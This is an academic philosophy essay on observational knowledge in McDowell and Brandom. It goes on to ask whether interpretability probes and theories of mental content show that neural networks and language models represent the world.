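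An experienced physicist glances at a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which electrically charged particles leave visible trails of droplets. She says at once that a mu-meson (now called a muon) has gone through. According to Gersel and colleagues, McDowell treats her knowledge as inferential even though she makes no inference at the time. On this view, her justification depends on a link between trails and particles that she could know about independently, and this link explains how she can know something about a particle her experience does not present.

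Gersel and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of "non-inferential". A judgement is psychologically non-inferential if the person reaches it without drawing an inference. It is epistemically non-inferential only if she can also defend it as knowledge without appealing to an inference from premises she could know independently of it. On McDowell's view, the cases compare as follows.

| Expert | What the expert is aware of | Draws an inference at the time? | Needs an inference to defend the judgement? |
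|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken-sexer | The chick, but not the features that reveal its sex | No | Yes, from the reliability of his inclinations |
| Physicist | The trail, but not the particle | No | Yes, from what such trails indicate |
| Birdwatcher | The bird, with its colour and shape | No | No |

The birdwatcher sees the bird she is talking about, while the physicist does not see the mu-meson. But her experience need not include the concept *cardinal*, just as the physicist's does not include the concept *mu-meson*. If McDowell wants to say that only the birdwatcher can do without an inference, he has to explain why.

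### Brandom's account of observation

Robert Brandom, who also takes the idea of the space of reasons from Sellars, thinks that no such explanation is needed, because experience never made the difference. In *No Experience Necessary* (2000), he separates three claims an empiricist might make: that we can't know contingent facts without perceptual experience, that concepts have no intelligible content apart from their relation to such experience, and that thinking is answerable to the world only through it. He attributes all three to McDowell.

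Brandom's own account of observation has two parts. The observer needs a reliable differential responsive disposition, which is a tendency to respond in one way to things of a certain kind and in other ways to other things. Parrots and thermostats have these too. The observer's response must also be a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured and rules out its being green all over, whereas a parrot's squawk doesn't commit it to anything. Other people can challenge the speaker's claim and use it as a premise of their own.

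A person who meets both conditions is observing, whatever he is conscious of. So the chicken-sexer can observe that a chick is male, and the physicist can observe a mu-meson. Brandom also relaxes Sellars's requirement that the speaker know that he is reliable. A hatchery manager who knows that the sexer is reliable and acts on his reports can credit him with knowledge, even if the sexer thinks he is guessing. This is a concession to externalism, the view that something the believer is unaware of can help to make a belief knowledge.

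McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018), denies that non-inferential knowledge requires any such concession. He argues that experience can do more than cause the observer to speak, and that we can explain how with a fully internalist account, on which she can appreciate what entitles her to her judgement. Black (2011), reviewing McDowell's book *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, quotes his description of perception as a capacity to have features of the environment "perceptually present to one's self-consciously rational awareness". Nothing that reveals the chick's sex is present to the chicken-sexer in this way, so he does not perceive its sex, however reliable he is.

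McDowell had made a related point in 1998, that the rational connection between what a person observes and what she judges is not an inference. In observation, he said, she judges that things are so in the light of their observably being so. What she goes by has the same content as what she judges, so an inference from one to the other would have the "stuttering" form "P; so P". Brandom explains reasons by the inferences that lead from one claim to another, but an inference from a claim to itself seems a poor model for what makes an observation rational.

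This is a good objection for colours, since the redness of the ball can be seen. But the cardinal example weakens it in the case that matters here. McDowell no longer holds that the birdwatcher's experience has the content that the bird is a cardinal, so he can't say that she bases her judgement on something with the same content. Brandom could say that McDowell now accepts his account for most of what people observe and rejects it only for colours, shapes and the like.

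*McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge* (Čukljević 2021) divides McDowell's objections into semantic ones, about the content of observation reports, and epistemic ones, about what makes those reports knowledge. It concludes that the epistemic objections face serious difficulty. The cardinal example seems to add to that difficulty. To resist Brandom, McDowell has to explain what entitles the birdwatcher to say "cardinal" in a way that does not equally entitle the chicken-sexer to say "male".

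### The Authority Model

Gersel and colleagues try to supply one on McDowell's behalf. They find a Comparison Model in *Mind and World*, on which a person checks her judgement against the content of her experience, but this model does not work for *cardinal*. They therefore consider whether something else about the experience could guarantee that the judgement is true. One option is to identify an experience partly by the thing it is an experience of. Nobody could then have had the birdwatcher's experience unless that very bird, which is a cardinal, had been there. But her friend's experience provides the same guarantee without giving him knowledge that the bird is a cardinal, so the person must also be able to appreciate the guarantee.

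Gersel and colleagues take their alternative from McDowell's reading of Sellars. Suppose someone asks a woman how she knows that a tie is green. On the Comparison Model, she replies that she sees that it is green, and she can then check that this implies that the tie is green. On what they call the Authority Model, she might begin with the same reply, but she would add that the light is good and that she can recognise green things in this kind of light. She is defending her authority to make judgements of this sort, and her defence would be just as good if the tie were blue and she had called it blue.

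A birdwatcher can back up her judgement that a bird is a cardinal by saying that she knows a cardinal when she sees one and has a clear view. To have the authority to say this, she must be able to recognise cardinals reliably, know that she can, and know when not to trust this ability. Even then, she may not know that the bird is a cardinal. If she is in a county full of painted decoys and happens to be looking at the only live cardinal, Gersel and colleagues say that her judgement is true by luck.

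Gersel and colleagues argue that background knowledge supports the birdwatcher's judgement differently from the chicken-sexer's. The chicken-sexer uses his knowledge as a premise. He would have the same inclinations if he knew nothing about his record, so the knowledge matters only because he can reason from it. On their account, the birdwatcher's knowledge is part of her ability, which she would not have if she did not know such things as when to resist the inclination to say "cardinal". When she says "I see that it's a cardinal", she is reporting an exercise of that ability. She does not need to infer that it is a cardinal from her reliability, the normal conditions and her inclination to say so.

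The contrast depends on the questionable claim that the birdwatcher could not have had her ability without the knowledge. A four-year-old might pick out cardinals very reliably before learning anything about bad light or decoys. Gersel and colleagues could say that the child has only a disposition, like the chicken-sexer's, which will become a capacity for knowledge as she learns when to distrust it. But a chicken-sexer could also learn when to distrust his. He might find that he does badly when tired or with an unfamiliar breed, and after a while his inclinations might stop arising in those conditions. He would then seem to have the same kind of authority. If we still want to deny him the birdwatcher's sort of knowledge, the remaining difference is that she is aware of the bird's colour and shape, while he is not aware of anything that bears on the chick's sex. Experience would then have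 a role after all, though perhaps only in making her aware of the relevant features.

The model's requirements may also seem too strict for ordinary perceivers. The philosopher Tyler Burge makes a similar complaint about accounts in Sellars's tradition. According to the blog post *is knowledge like putting* (2011), McDowell replies that the space of reasons concerns how a person's reasons are structured, not which inferences she actually makes. This reply helps with adults who never stop to think about the light, but less with small children, who could not say anything about the light if asked.

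### Why the model threatens conceptual content

Gersel and colleagues think that the Authority Model preserves the birdwatcher's knowledge but creates a problem for McDowell. If it can explain her right to say "cardinal", it might also explain her right to say "red". The bird's redness is present to her in a way that its being a cardinal is not. But we could accept this and still hold that the redness is present without any concepts, and that her right to say "red" comes from a capacity to recognise red, together with the knowledge that belongs to it. Experience would then need no conceptual content, the conclusion McDowell has resisted since *Mind and World*.

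McDowell usually accuses such proposals of the Myth of the Given. Gersel and colleagues argue that the accusation fails here. On this proposal, a raw sensation justifies a judgement only together with recognitional capacities and background knowledge, and the justification does not come from non-conceptual content that the perceiver cannot assess. The perceiver uses rational capacities throughout. McDowell says that some of the concepts we use in perceptual knowledge can be absent from the experience, but not all of them. Gersel and colleagues say it is not obvious why they could not all be absent.

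McDowell hints at an answer when he says that experience itself entitles us to judgements about colour, whereas it only "figures in" our entitlement to call something a cardinal. That would limit the Authority Model to cases like the cardinal, but it describes the limit without giving the reason McDowell needs. One of the three, Gersel, has attempted an argument of this kind in another paper, so he at least considers the question open.

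On the general version of the Authority Model, a person can be fully entitled to say even that the bird is red, and able to defend saying it, without having been in an earlier state with that content. This is awkward for anyone who wants to find contents inside a perceiver.

### Machines and the space of reasons

A machine can respond reliably, but whether it can have authority is disputed. The most direct argument that language models can't have it comes from followers of Brandom. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, begins with Brandom's view that the meaning of an expression lies in its role in inferences. That role is determined by the norms people hold each other to, not by the inferences they happen to draw. Understanding a word therefore means following norms, not just behaving as if one did. Sambrotta thinks that only something we can hold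 responsible for its mistakes can follow norms, and that we can't hold today's systems responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward.

A later paper, "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", reaches a similar conclusion, and Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) supports and extends it. According to the commentary, a chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and retract what it said, but it only simulates assertion, because it undertakes no commitments. Nor is it usually asserting things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, because there is usually no identifiable person who stands behind the particular words. Sambrotta also rejects the comparison with a small child, who asserts things in a partial way, on the grounds that the child has begun to respond to norms of inference while the model responds only to statistical norms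 about which words go together.

This last claim is the weakest part of the argument. Developers train models to continue text, but they also reward them for proofs and programs that pass a check, and a proof fails a check because a step doesn't follow, not because its wording is unusual. We could also describe a child's learning as changes in the strengths of connections between neurons, but we wouldn't conclude that the child responds only to neural norms. Sambrotta can reply that correcting a system is not the same as treating it as answerable. That is a better argument, but it makes the answer depend mainly on the system's standing among the people who deal with it, and much less on how it was trained.

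Marchettoni (2025) also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that being able to play Brandom's game is enough to bring an AI system into the space of reasons, and that a deep neural network's complexity does not prevent it from being a rational agent. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, likewise treat Brandom's semantics as a possible foundation for understanding language models, partly because it does not explain meaning in terms of representation. So accepting Brandom's account does not settle whether machines can enter the space of reasons. Much depends on whether playing the game well enough amounts to really playing it, and Sambrotta insists that performance alone can't establish this.

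There is little direct evidence about how well models play the game of giving and asking for reasons. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a short answer from Claude Sonnet, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, as a set of commitments. He then pressed the model to use more moral vocabulary and told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back the commitments that the finding had undermined. The test is sensible, though one answer from one model can't show much about models in general.

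Others look for a different standard of knowledge. Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. One of Davies's conditions, causal systematicity, requires roughly that all the responses the piece of knowledge would explain have a common internal cause. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that features of language models' architecture allow them to. L. A. Paul proposes designing a concept of knowledge for language models instead of analysing the one we apply to people. A model could know a great deal in either sense without having the birdwatcher's kind of authority, so both proposals are compatible with Sambrotta's conclusion, as long as we keep the different senses of "know" separate.

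McDowell does not think that everything outside the space of reasons is ignorant. He denies that a dog sees only patterns of colour and not objects, and he says animals are perceptually sensitive to things such as predators and prey. He says we did not need the idea of a space of reasons to understand what it is to be "on to things". When he follows Sellars in placing knowledge in the space of reasons, he means the knowledge of rational beings. Someone who agreed with Sambrotta could therefore still ask whether a machine has something like a dog's knowledge. But McDowell connects animal perception with the life of a creature that hunts and escapes, and an image classifier has no such life.

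### A probe that decodes "cardinal"

None of these philosophers applies the dispute to probes, and they might not accept the application that follows. Suppose an image classifier with twenty layers takes photographs of birds and outputs the name of a species. A researcher trains a linear probe on layer 10, and it separates cardinals from other birds with 95% accuracy. We could understand this in at least three ways:

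- **Early content:** layer 10 already presents the bird as a cardinal, and the later layers pass this on. Matthews's account of the birdwatcher, on which her experience contains whatever she can recognise, is the human parallel.
- **Later recognition:** layer 10 registers only such things as colours and shapes, and the later layers respond to these by producing "cardinal". This resembles McDowell's account since 2008.
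- **Reliability without knowledge:** the network responds reliably to cardinals but does not know that anything is one, like a chicken-sexer who has never learned his record.

Early content and later recognition are rival descriptions of layer 10. Reliability without knowledge concerns the network as a whole and is compatible with either. The parallel with people is also loose, because McDowell is talking about what is present to a conscious person, and a classifier need not have anything present to it at any layer.

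The probe's accuracy is compatible with both early content and later recognition. Suppose layer 10 has just three relevant entries, one each for red plumage, a crest and a black mask, and each entry is 1 if the photograph shows that feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with weights (4, 4, 4) and a constant of −10 gives a total of 2 when all three are present, so p = sigmoid(2), or about 0.88. If one is missing, the total is −2 and p is about 0.12. The probe can pick out typical male cardinals, but no entry in the layer stands for cardinals. The researcher supplied that category with the labels, and the probe learned to combine the three features. It would be doing for layer 10 what the birdwatcher's recognitional capacity does for her experience. A probe attached to her friend's visual system might do equally well, even though he has never heard of cardinals.

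Researchers can build a counterpart to the friend for a network, though not for a person, by training a second network on photographs that include no cardinals. They can then fit a new probe to its layer 10. If this probe finds cardinals almost as well as the original one did, the original result gives no support to early content. If it does much worse, training on cardinals must have changed layer 10 in the first network. That would favour early content, but not conclusively, since the training may only have made the layer more sensitive to crests and masks. Something similar could happen in people if Nagase is right that knowledge can reshape how a person perceives.

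The researchers could go further and freeze the first ten layers of the second network while training the later layers to name cardinals. If it learned to do so as well as the original, the versions before and after this training would have identical activations at layer 10 for every photograph, but only the later version could name a cardinal. This would be close to a working model of McDowell's two observers. It would show that a network *can* recognise cardinals without any earlier state that is specific to them, but not that the original network works this way.

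Photographs of female cardinals, which are mostly brown, and male summer tanagers, which are red all over, can also help separate species from colour. If layer 10 groups male and female cardinals together, and apart from tanagers and other brown birds, it is tracking something closer to species than to colour. If it groups the females with the brown birds, and only later layers bring the sexes together, recognition is better described as happening in those later layers. Both sexes have a crest and a thick reddish bill, so the comparison should include photographs that hide these features.

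Steering alone does not help much, because both views can explain its results. Suppose the researcher pushes the activation at layer 10 along the probe's direction and the output changes from "tanager" to "cardinal". Someone who believes in early content will say that the layer now represents the bird as a cardinal. Someone who believes in later recognition will say that the push added a crest and a mask, and that the later layers responded to these as usual. A better experiment would first remove from the probe's direction its components along the directions for colour, crest, mask and other such features, and then push along what is left. If the output still changed, that would suggest that the layer contains something more than these features, but only if the researcher's list of features was complete.

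The choice between the two descriptions matters most when the probe and the output disagree. Suppose the probe indicates a cardinal and the network outputs "tanager". If layer 10 has the content that the bird is a cardinal, the network identified the bird correctly and then lost or overrode the answer. People who say that a model knows more than it tells us usually mean something like this. On the later-recognition account, the network may never have identified the bird. Like the friend on the lawn, it registered the evidence but failed to recognise what it was evidence of, and only the probe classified the bird as a cardinal. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a probe recovered the right candidate on trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, and this result fits both accounts.

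None of these experiments would show whether the network knows anything. By Brandom's standard, the classifier is closer to the parrot than to the chicken-sexer, who at least understands what "male" rules out. The classifier produces a label and can do nothing else with it. On the Authority Model, we would check whether a system takes account of its own reliability, for example by declining to name birds photographed under red light. A classifier could pass that test with a second detector for unusual lighting, but this might only add another reliable response to the first. A system that combined vision with language could also explain that red light makes brown birds look red, withdraw an earlier identification for that reason, and apply the same caution to a different photograph the next day.

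Marchettoni could count a consistent record of this as evidence that the system belongs in the space of reasons. Sambrotta would not, because he thinks good performance can't establish that. He would not accept a probe's reading as evidence either. The title of his 2023 paper adapts Wittgenstein's remark that even God could not have found out who we were talking about by looking into our minds. Sambrotta takes this to mean that following a rule does not consist in having inner representations of any kind. If he is right, no activation could show that a system follows the norms for using "cardinal", however well a probe could read it.

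## What gives a network's state its content

A layer may represent a bird as a cardinal or only register its colour and shape. To decide which, we need to know what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have proposed several answers, mostly with animals in mind, but these conflict even in simple cases.

Suppose engineers train an image classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs, half of wolves and half of dogs. By chance, all the wolves are standing in snow and all the dogs are on grass. After training, a unit in a middle layer is active for every wolf photograph and no dog photograph. The engineers then test new photographs and find that the unit is also active for a husky in snow and for a wolf on grass. The unit might mean "wolf", "snow" or "wolf or snow". Its response to the husky is a mistake if it means "wolf", its response to the wolf on grass is a mistake if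 it means "snow", and neither response is a mistake if it means "wolf or snow".

| Photograph | If it means "wolf" | If it means "snow" | If it means "wolf or snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Husky in snow | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Wolf on grass | Correct | Error | Correct |

The last column seems illegitimate, because if we can add whatever activates a state to its content, the state can never misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It is also a practical problem, because a researcher who finds a unit that responds to wolves and to something else has to decide whether the unit detects both accurately or detects wolves with some errors.

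### Why correlation is not enough

Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. On his definition, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1 (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). In the training photographs, the unit's activity makes it certain that there is a wolf and that there is snow, so it carries both pieces of information.

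Other theorists ask only how much a state reduces uncertainty. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose the engineers collect equal numbers of wolves in snow, wolves on grass, dogs in snow and dogs on grass, and the unit is active for all but the last group. Its activity carries about 0.31 bits of information on whether there is a wolf, 0.31 on whether there is snow, and 0.81 on whether there is a wolf or snow. If content were whatever a state carries most information about, the unit would mean "wolf or snow" and would never be wrong.

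Information in Dretske's sense can't be false, so he proposed that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. The state can then be wrong when it occurs later. But this doesn't settle whether the unit represents wolves or snow, because it carried information about both when its training ended.

In Jerry Fodor's causal theory, what a thought is about depends on how its causes are related. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras make them think it. Zebras would still make them think it even if painted mules did not. Fodor concludes that the thought is about zebras and is mistaken when a mule causes it.

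Fodor's theory favors "wolf" if snow activates the unit only because wolves do. To test this, the engineers could suppress the early features that respond to white ground and see whether a wolf on grass still activates the unit. They could then suppress the features for ears and muzzles instead and see whether an empty snowfield still activates it. If each connection survives without the other, neither depends on the other, and Fodor's theory gives no reason to prefer "wolf". One could say that the connection to snow formed only because the labels tracked wolves, but that appeals to the unit's history.

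### What training selected the state to do

Teleological theories start from that history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even when a particular heart fails at it. Ruth Millikan and others argue that what a state represents likewise depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do, and that misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

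In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection. Genetic mutations are random, while training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes supply a standard for what counts as working normally.

On this approach the natural answer is "wolf". The unit survived training because it led the classifier to answer "wolf" when there was a wolf, so its response to the husky is an error. But teleological theorists disagree about cases like this one. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past. According to Nicholas Shea, frogs kept doing this because the things were usually flies, or at least food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed. Karen Neander says the toad's relevant perceptual state represents only something small, dark and moving, because its function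 is to respond to such things. A follower of Neander might say that the unit represents white ground or a certain outline, and that the mistake happens later, when other layers turn this into "wolf".

A second team, studying the weather, could train a network on the same 1,000 photographs from the same starting weights, but with the labels 1 for snow and 0 for no snow instead of 1 for wolf and 0 for dog. Every photograph would get the same number as before, so training would do the same arithmetic and end with the same weights. On a theory like Millikan's, the unit plausibly means "wolf" in the first team's network and "snow" in the second's, although no probe or intervention could tell the two networks apart.

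On the theory that a state's content depends partly on how the network was trained, two networks with identical activations can have states with different contents. We already accept something similar about photographs, since a picture of one identical twin is not a picture of the other, however alike they look. The comparison is a reason to doubt that this consequence refutes the theory, although some people will think it does. If the theory is right, researchers need to know how a network was trained, as well as its activations, before they can say what a probe is reading.

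### Matching the structure of the world

A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Structural theories extend this idea to minds. On these theories, a set of internal states represents a set of things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things. A single unit has no structure of its own, so we would have to look at patterns across the whole layer. If the pattern for wolves lies close to those for coyotes and foxes, and far from those for frost and ice, that favours reading its content as "wolf".

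Shared structure is too common to give a state content by itself. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog doesn't represent the asteroids, which have nothing to do with whether it catches flies. Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success at some task depends on how good the match is.

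Many current theories combine these ideas. Shea describes a family of them in which representations are internal states that have a usable relation to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, and that interact with one another to help perform a task. On these theories, the task largely determines whether a state represents "wolf" or "snow".

### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it meets three conditions:

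- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that philosophers with different theories can accept, not as a strict definition. Harding's example is BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That can explain the mistake only if some state in the model can represent a noun as a verb.

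Information is the easiest condition to test, because a probe can succeed only if the activations carry a minimum amount of mutual information about the property.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers erase it from the model's activations, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model does worse. It is hard to confirm that the information is gone, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, and counts an erasure only if it makes every plausible probe less certain. The plausible probes might be those that are linear and no bigger than they need to be. It is also hard to leave everything else alone, because the same activations carry other information. Given "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave", and erasing the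 information about which nouns are singular should make the two about equally probable. But if the erasure also damages the information about which noun is the subject, we learn little about whether BERT uses the information about number.

To test for misrepresentation, the intervention has to change which property the later layers treat the input as having. In the "waltzes" case, researchers could push the activation from the verb region to the noun region. If BERT then accepts the sentence, it had probably misrepresented the word as a verb. Pushing the activation for a correctly classified noun into the verb region should make BERT mistake that noun for a verb.

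Harding's tests alone can't settle what the unit in the wolf classifier represents. In the original photographs, any probe for wolves is also a probe for snow, so the engineers need the mixed photographs to erase one without the other. They also need to decide what counts as doing worse, which depends on the network's task. If the task is to tell wolves from dogs, the unit misrepresents the husky, and if it is to detect snow, the unit misrepresents the wolf on grass. In Harding's tests the researcher chooses the task, whereas Millikan's theory tries to derive it from the network's history.

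Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes similar conditions but leaves out misrepresentation. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman objects that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. A driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will still navigate the highways well, and someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

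These examples show that misrepresentation is not enough to explain failure. They don't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it, since both maps can be wrong. Yetman may not need to require that representations can misrepresent in order to explain how models behave, but anyone who wants to say that a probe has found something true or false does need that requirement.

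### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy a condition from each of the leading theories of content. They hypothesize that activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They take successful probes as evidence that activations carry information. To test whether activations have causal influence, they describe editing the activation for "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". Experiments of this kind have worked for grammatical number and for positions in a board game.

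Fodor also required that representations interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Musker and Pavlick tested this with stories that psychologists had used with people. In one, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and the question is whether the result is a mop. GPT-4's answers, like people's, depended more on an object's physical structure and how someone used it than on why someone made it. Musker and Pavlick are reluctant to infer that GPT-4 contains a causal model of mops, since they saw only its answers.

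Shai and colleagues provide better evidence because they examined the networks' internal activations. They trained transformers only on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models' activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, even when the pattern was a fractal.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures, such as models that learned that A is B but could not say that B is A. They accept that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

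Their case is persuasive against anyone who thinks that nothing in a language model could represent anything. It gives less support to the claim that any particular activation represents something, because the evidence comes from different states in different models. Showing that a state in one model carries information and that a state in another has the right structure doesn't show that any single state has both. Much of the evidence also concerns properties such as colour and number. A state that represents plurality has content like that of the word "bridge", rather than that of the sentence "The bridge is closed".

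### Could a model be a look-up table?

A look-up table lists inputs beside outputs, and a system that uses one finds its answer without working it out. With a big enough table, a system could perform any finite task that another system performs using representations. Language models have billions of weights, so perhaps they store enormous tables of text and draw on them with some randomness. If so, we would not need to suppose that they represent anything. Yetman finds versions of this view in several well-known criticisms of language models.

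Tables don't extend to new cases, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 won't give you 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for inputs that a model can't have memorised. One of the best examples comes from Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty colour codes from one part of the spectrum, with their names. Each code consists of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. When Patel and Pavlick then asked for the names of codes from other parts of the spectrum, the right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random.

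The model might have seen those pairs of colours and codes on the internet, so Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole system of codes. This gave each colour an unfamiliar code but preserved the relations between colours. The model scored only 36%, but it did just as well as it had with the original codes. Memorised pairs can't explain that, because the rotated codes probably appeared nowhere in its training text. Yetman adds that Othello-GPT, a model trained on board-game moves, made legal moves in kinds of games that were missing from its training.

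Perhaps the table is fuzzy and groups similar inputs together. A translation program that has stored "kitten" could then translate "kitty", because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such groupings are representations of features of the input. This seems right, but the conclusion requires little, since such a program represents pairs of letters and perhaps nothing about cats. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

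### Can a system trained on text reach the world?

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar string of characters leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad's worry was about programs that manipulate symbols, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same worry about the vectors in neural networks.

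They separate five things people call grounding. A representation might be connected to the thing it stands for, to sensation and movement, to other words, to the shared usage of a group of speakers, or to a body of knowledge. They argue that the first, referential grounding, is the one that matters here, because links to other words alone don't connect a word to what it stands for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

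Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It listens to two English speakers until it can imitate one of them, though it has never seen a coconut or anything else they talk about. Bender and Koller think the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that language models are in the same position.

One answer is that text causally connects a model to the world. Coconuts cause people to write about coconuts, and their writing shapes the model's activations. People rely on similar causal chains when they read about quarks or ancient cities. Williams objects that words often occur without the things they stand for. We write about absent, future and fictional coconuts, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But this objection is stronger against theories that require a state to correlate with the thing's presence at the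 time than against theories that base content on causal history.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a causal chain. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. In a 2026 post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say their most straightforward argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers reward accurate answers at this stage, and accuracy depends on the world. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve a state because the information it carries about the world helps to produce accurate answers. They think that predicting text may sometimes be enough too, most plausibly in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

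An example from Williams shows why the kind of training matters. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to predict what people write. The first stage of training rewards only prediction. In fine-tuning, people often rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, so a false answer can count against a model because it is false.

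This reply depends on the raters being right, though. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw". Training might then select states that track what raters believe rather than what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that frogs sometimes get rewarded for the wrong thing as well, and that what matters is why the reward usually came. That seems reasonable for capitals, but less convincing where raters are often wrong or reward an answer for sounding right.

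Williams also asks whether structural correspondences could connect a model to the world. Researchers have found that activations for colour words mirror the similarities between colours, and that activations for cities mirror their positions on the globe. But the statistics of language also partly mirror these relations. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar contexts, so a model might be exploiting a match with patterns of word use, and its match with the colours themselves would be a side effect.

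Williams suggests separating the two by looking for cases where the facts and the patterns of word use diverge. Canberra is Australia's capital, for example, but writers probably mention Australia more often with Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the facts about capitals or the patterns of word use, and see which change improves its performance more. They would have to judge a pure predictor by how likely its text is and a fine-tuned chatbot by whether its answers are true.

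Nobody seems to have done quite this experiment, but two studies come near it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that turned countries into capitals when they added it to a model's activations, so that "China" led to "Beijing". It had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that relations between activations can influence what a model says, rather than just being patterns that researchers can find. Chen and colleagues used a probe for latitude and longitude to push activations away from a city's true position, and their models became worse at naming the city's country. However, the models had no fine-tuning from human feedback, so Williams thinks the proper standard for them was producing likely text rather than geographical truth. The study also made no comparison with patterns of word use. Williams concludes that models trained on text could represent the world, but that we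 don't yet know whether they do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a system a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to be about the world. A model that takes in images might represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's existing states were selected for. They are more interested in recent robot models whose training links perception and action to success.

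A network's contents may not match human concepts. If so, "wolf", "snow" and "wolf or snow" might all be poor translations of a content that English has no word for. A probe trained on human labels would not reveal this, because it can only sort states into the categories the researcher gave it.

Wojciech Kryszak objects in a comment on the post that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such devices have very simple contents, as Goldstein and Levinstein more or less do for robot vacuum cleaners. They say explicitly that having states with content doesn't require a mind.

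### Do internal states need a speaker's intentions?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning, so their outputs mean no more than an ant's trail that happens to look like a sentence. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment seems to depend on what she intends. If she thinks she sees the animal but it is a cricket bat, most people would probably say that she has said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. A string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something about the speaker has to connect it to a particular language. We can still learn from a model's outputs, because we interpret them as if a competent speaker had produced them.

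Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can inherit meanings from the people whose text it learned from. Someone who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use the name to refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that a speaker inherits a name's meaning only if they intend to use the name as others do. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when they call the aardvark by it.

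Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs need intentions behind them to have meaning, the requirement doesn't carry over to internal states. Words need intentions because they are conventional signs that people use to communicate. Intentions also have content, and if each one needed a further intention to give it that content, the regress would be infinite. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't suggest that intentions need this. On their account, an implicit belief has content because its parts correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. This is close to a structural theory, and whether an activation satisfies it depends on the activation, not on anyone's intentions. So a model's internal state could be about bats even if the sentence it helped to produce was meaningless.

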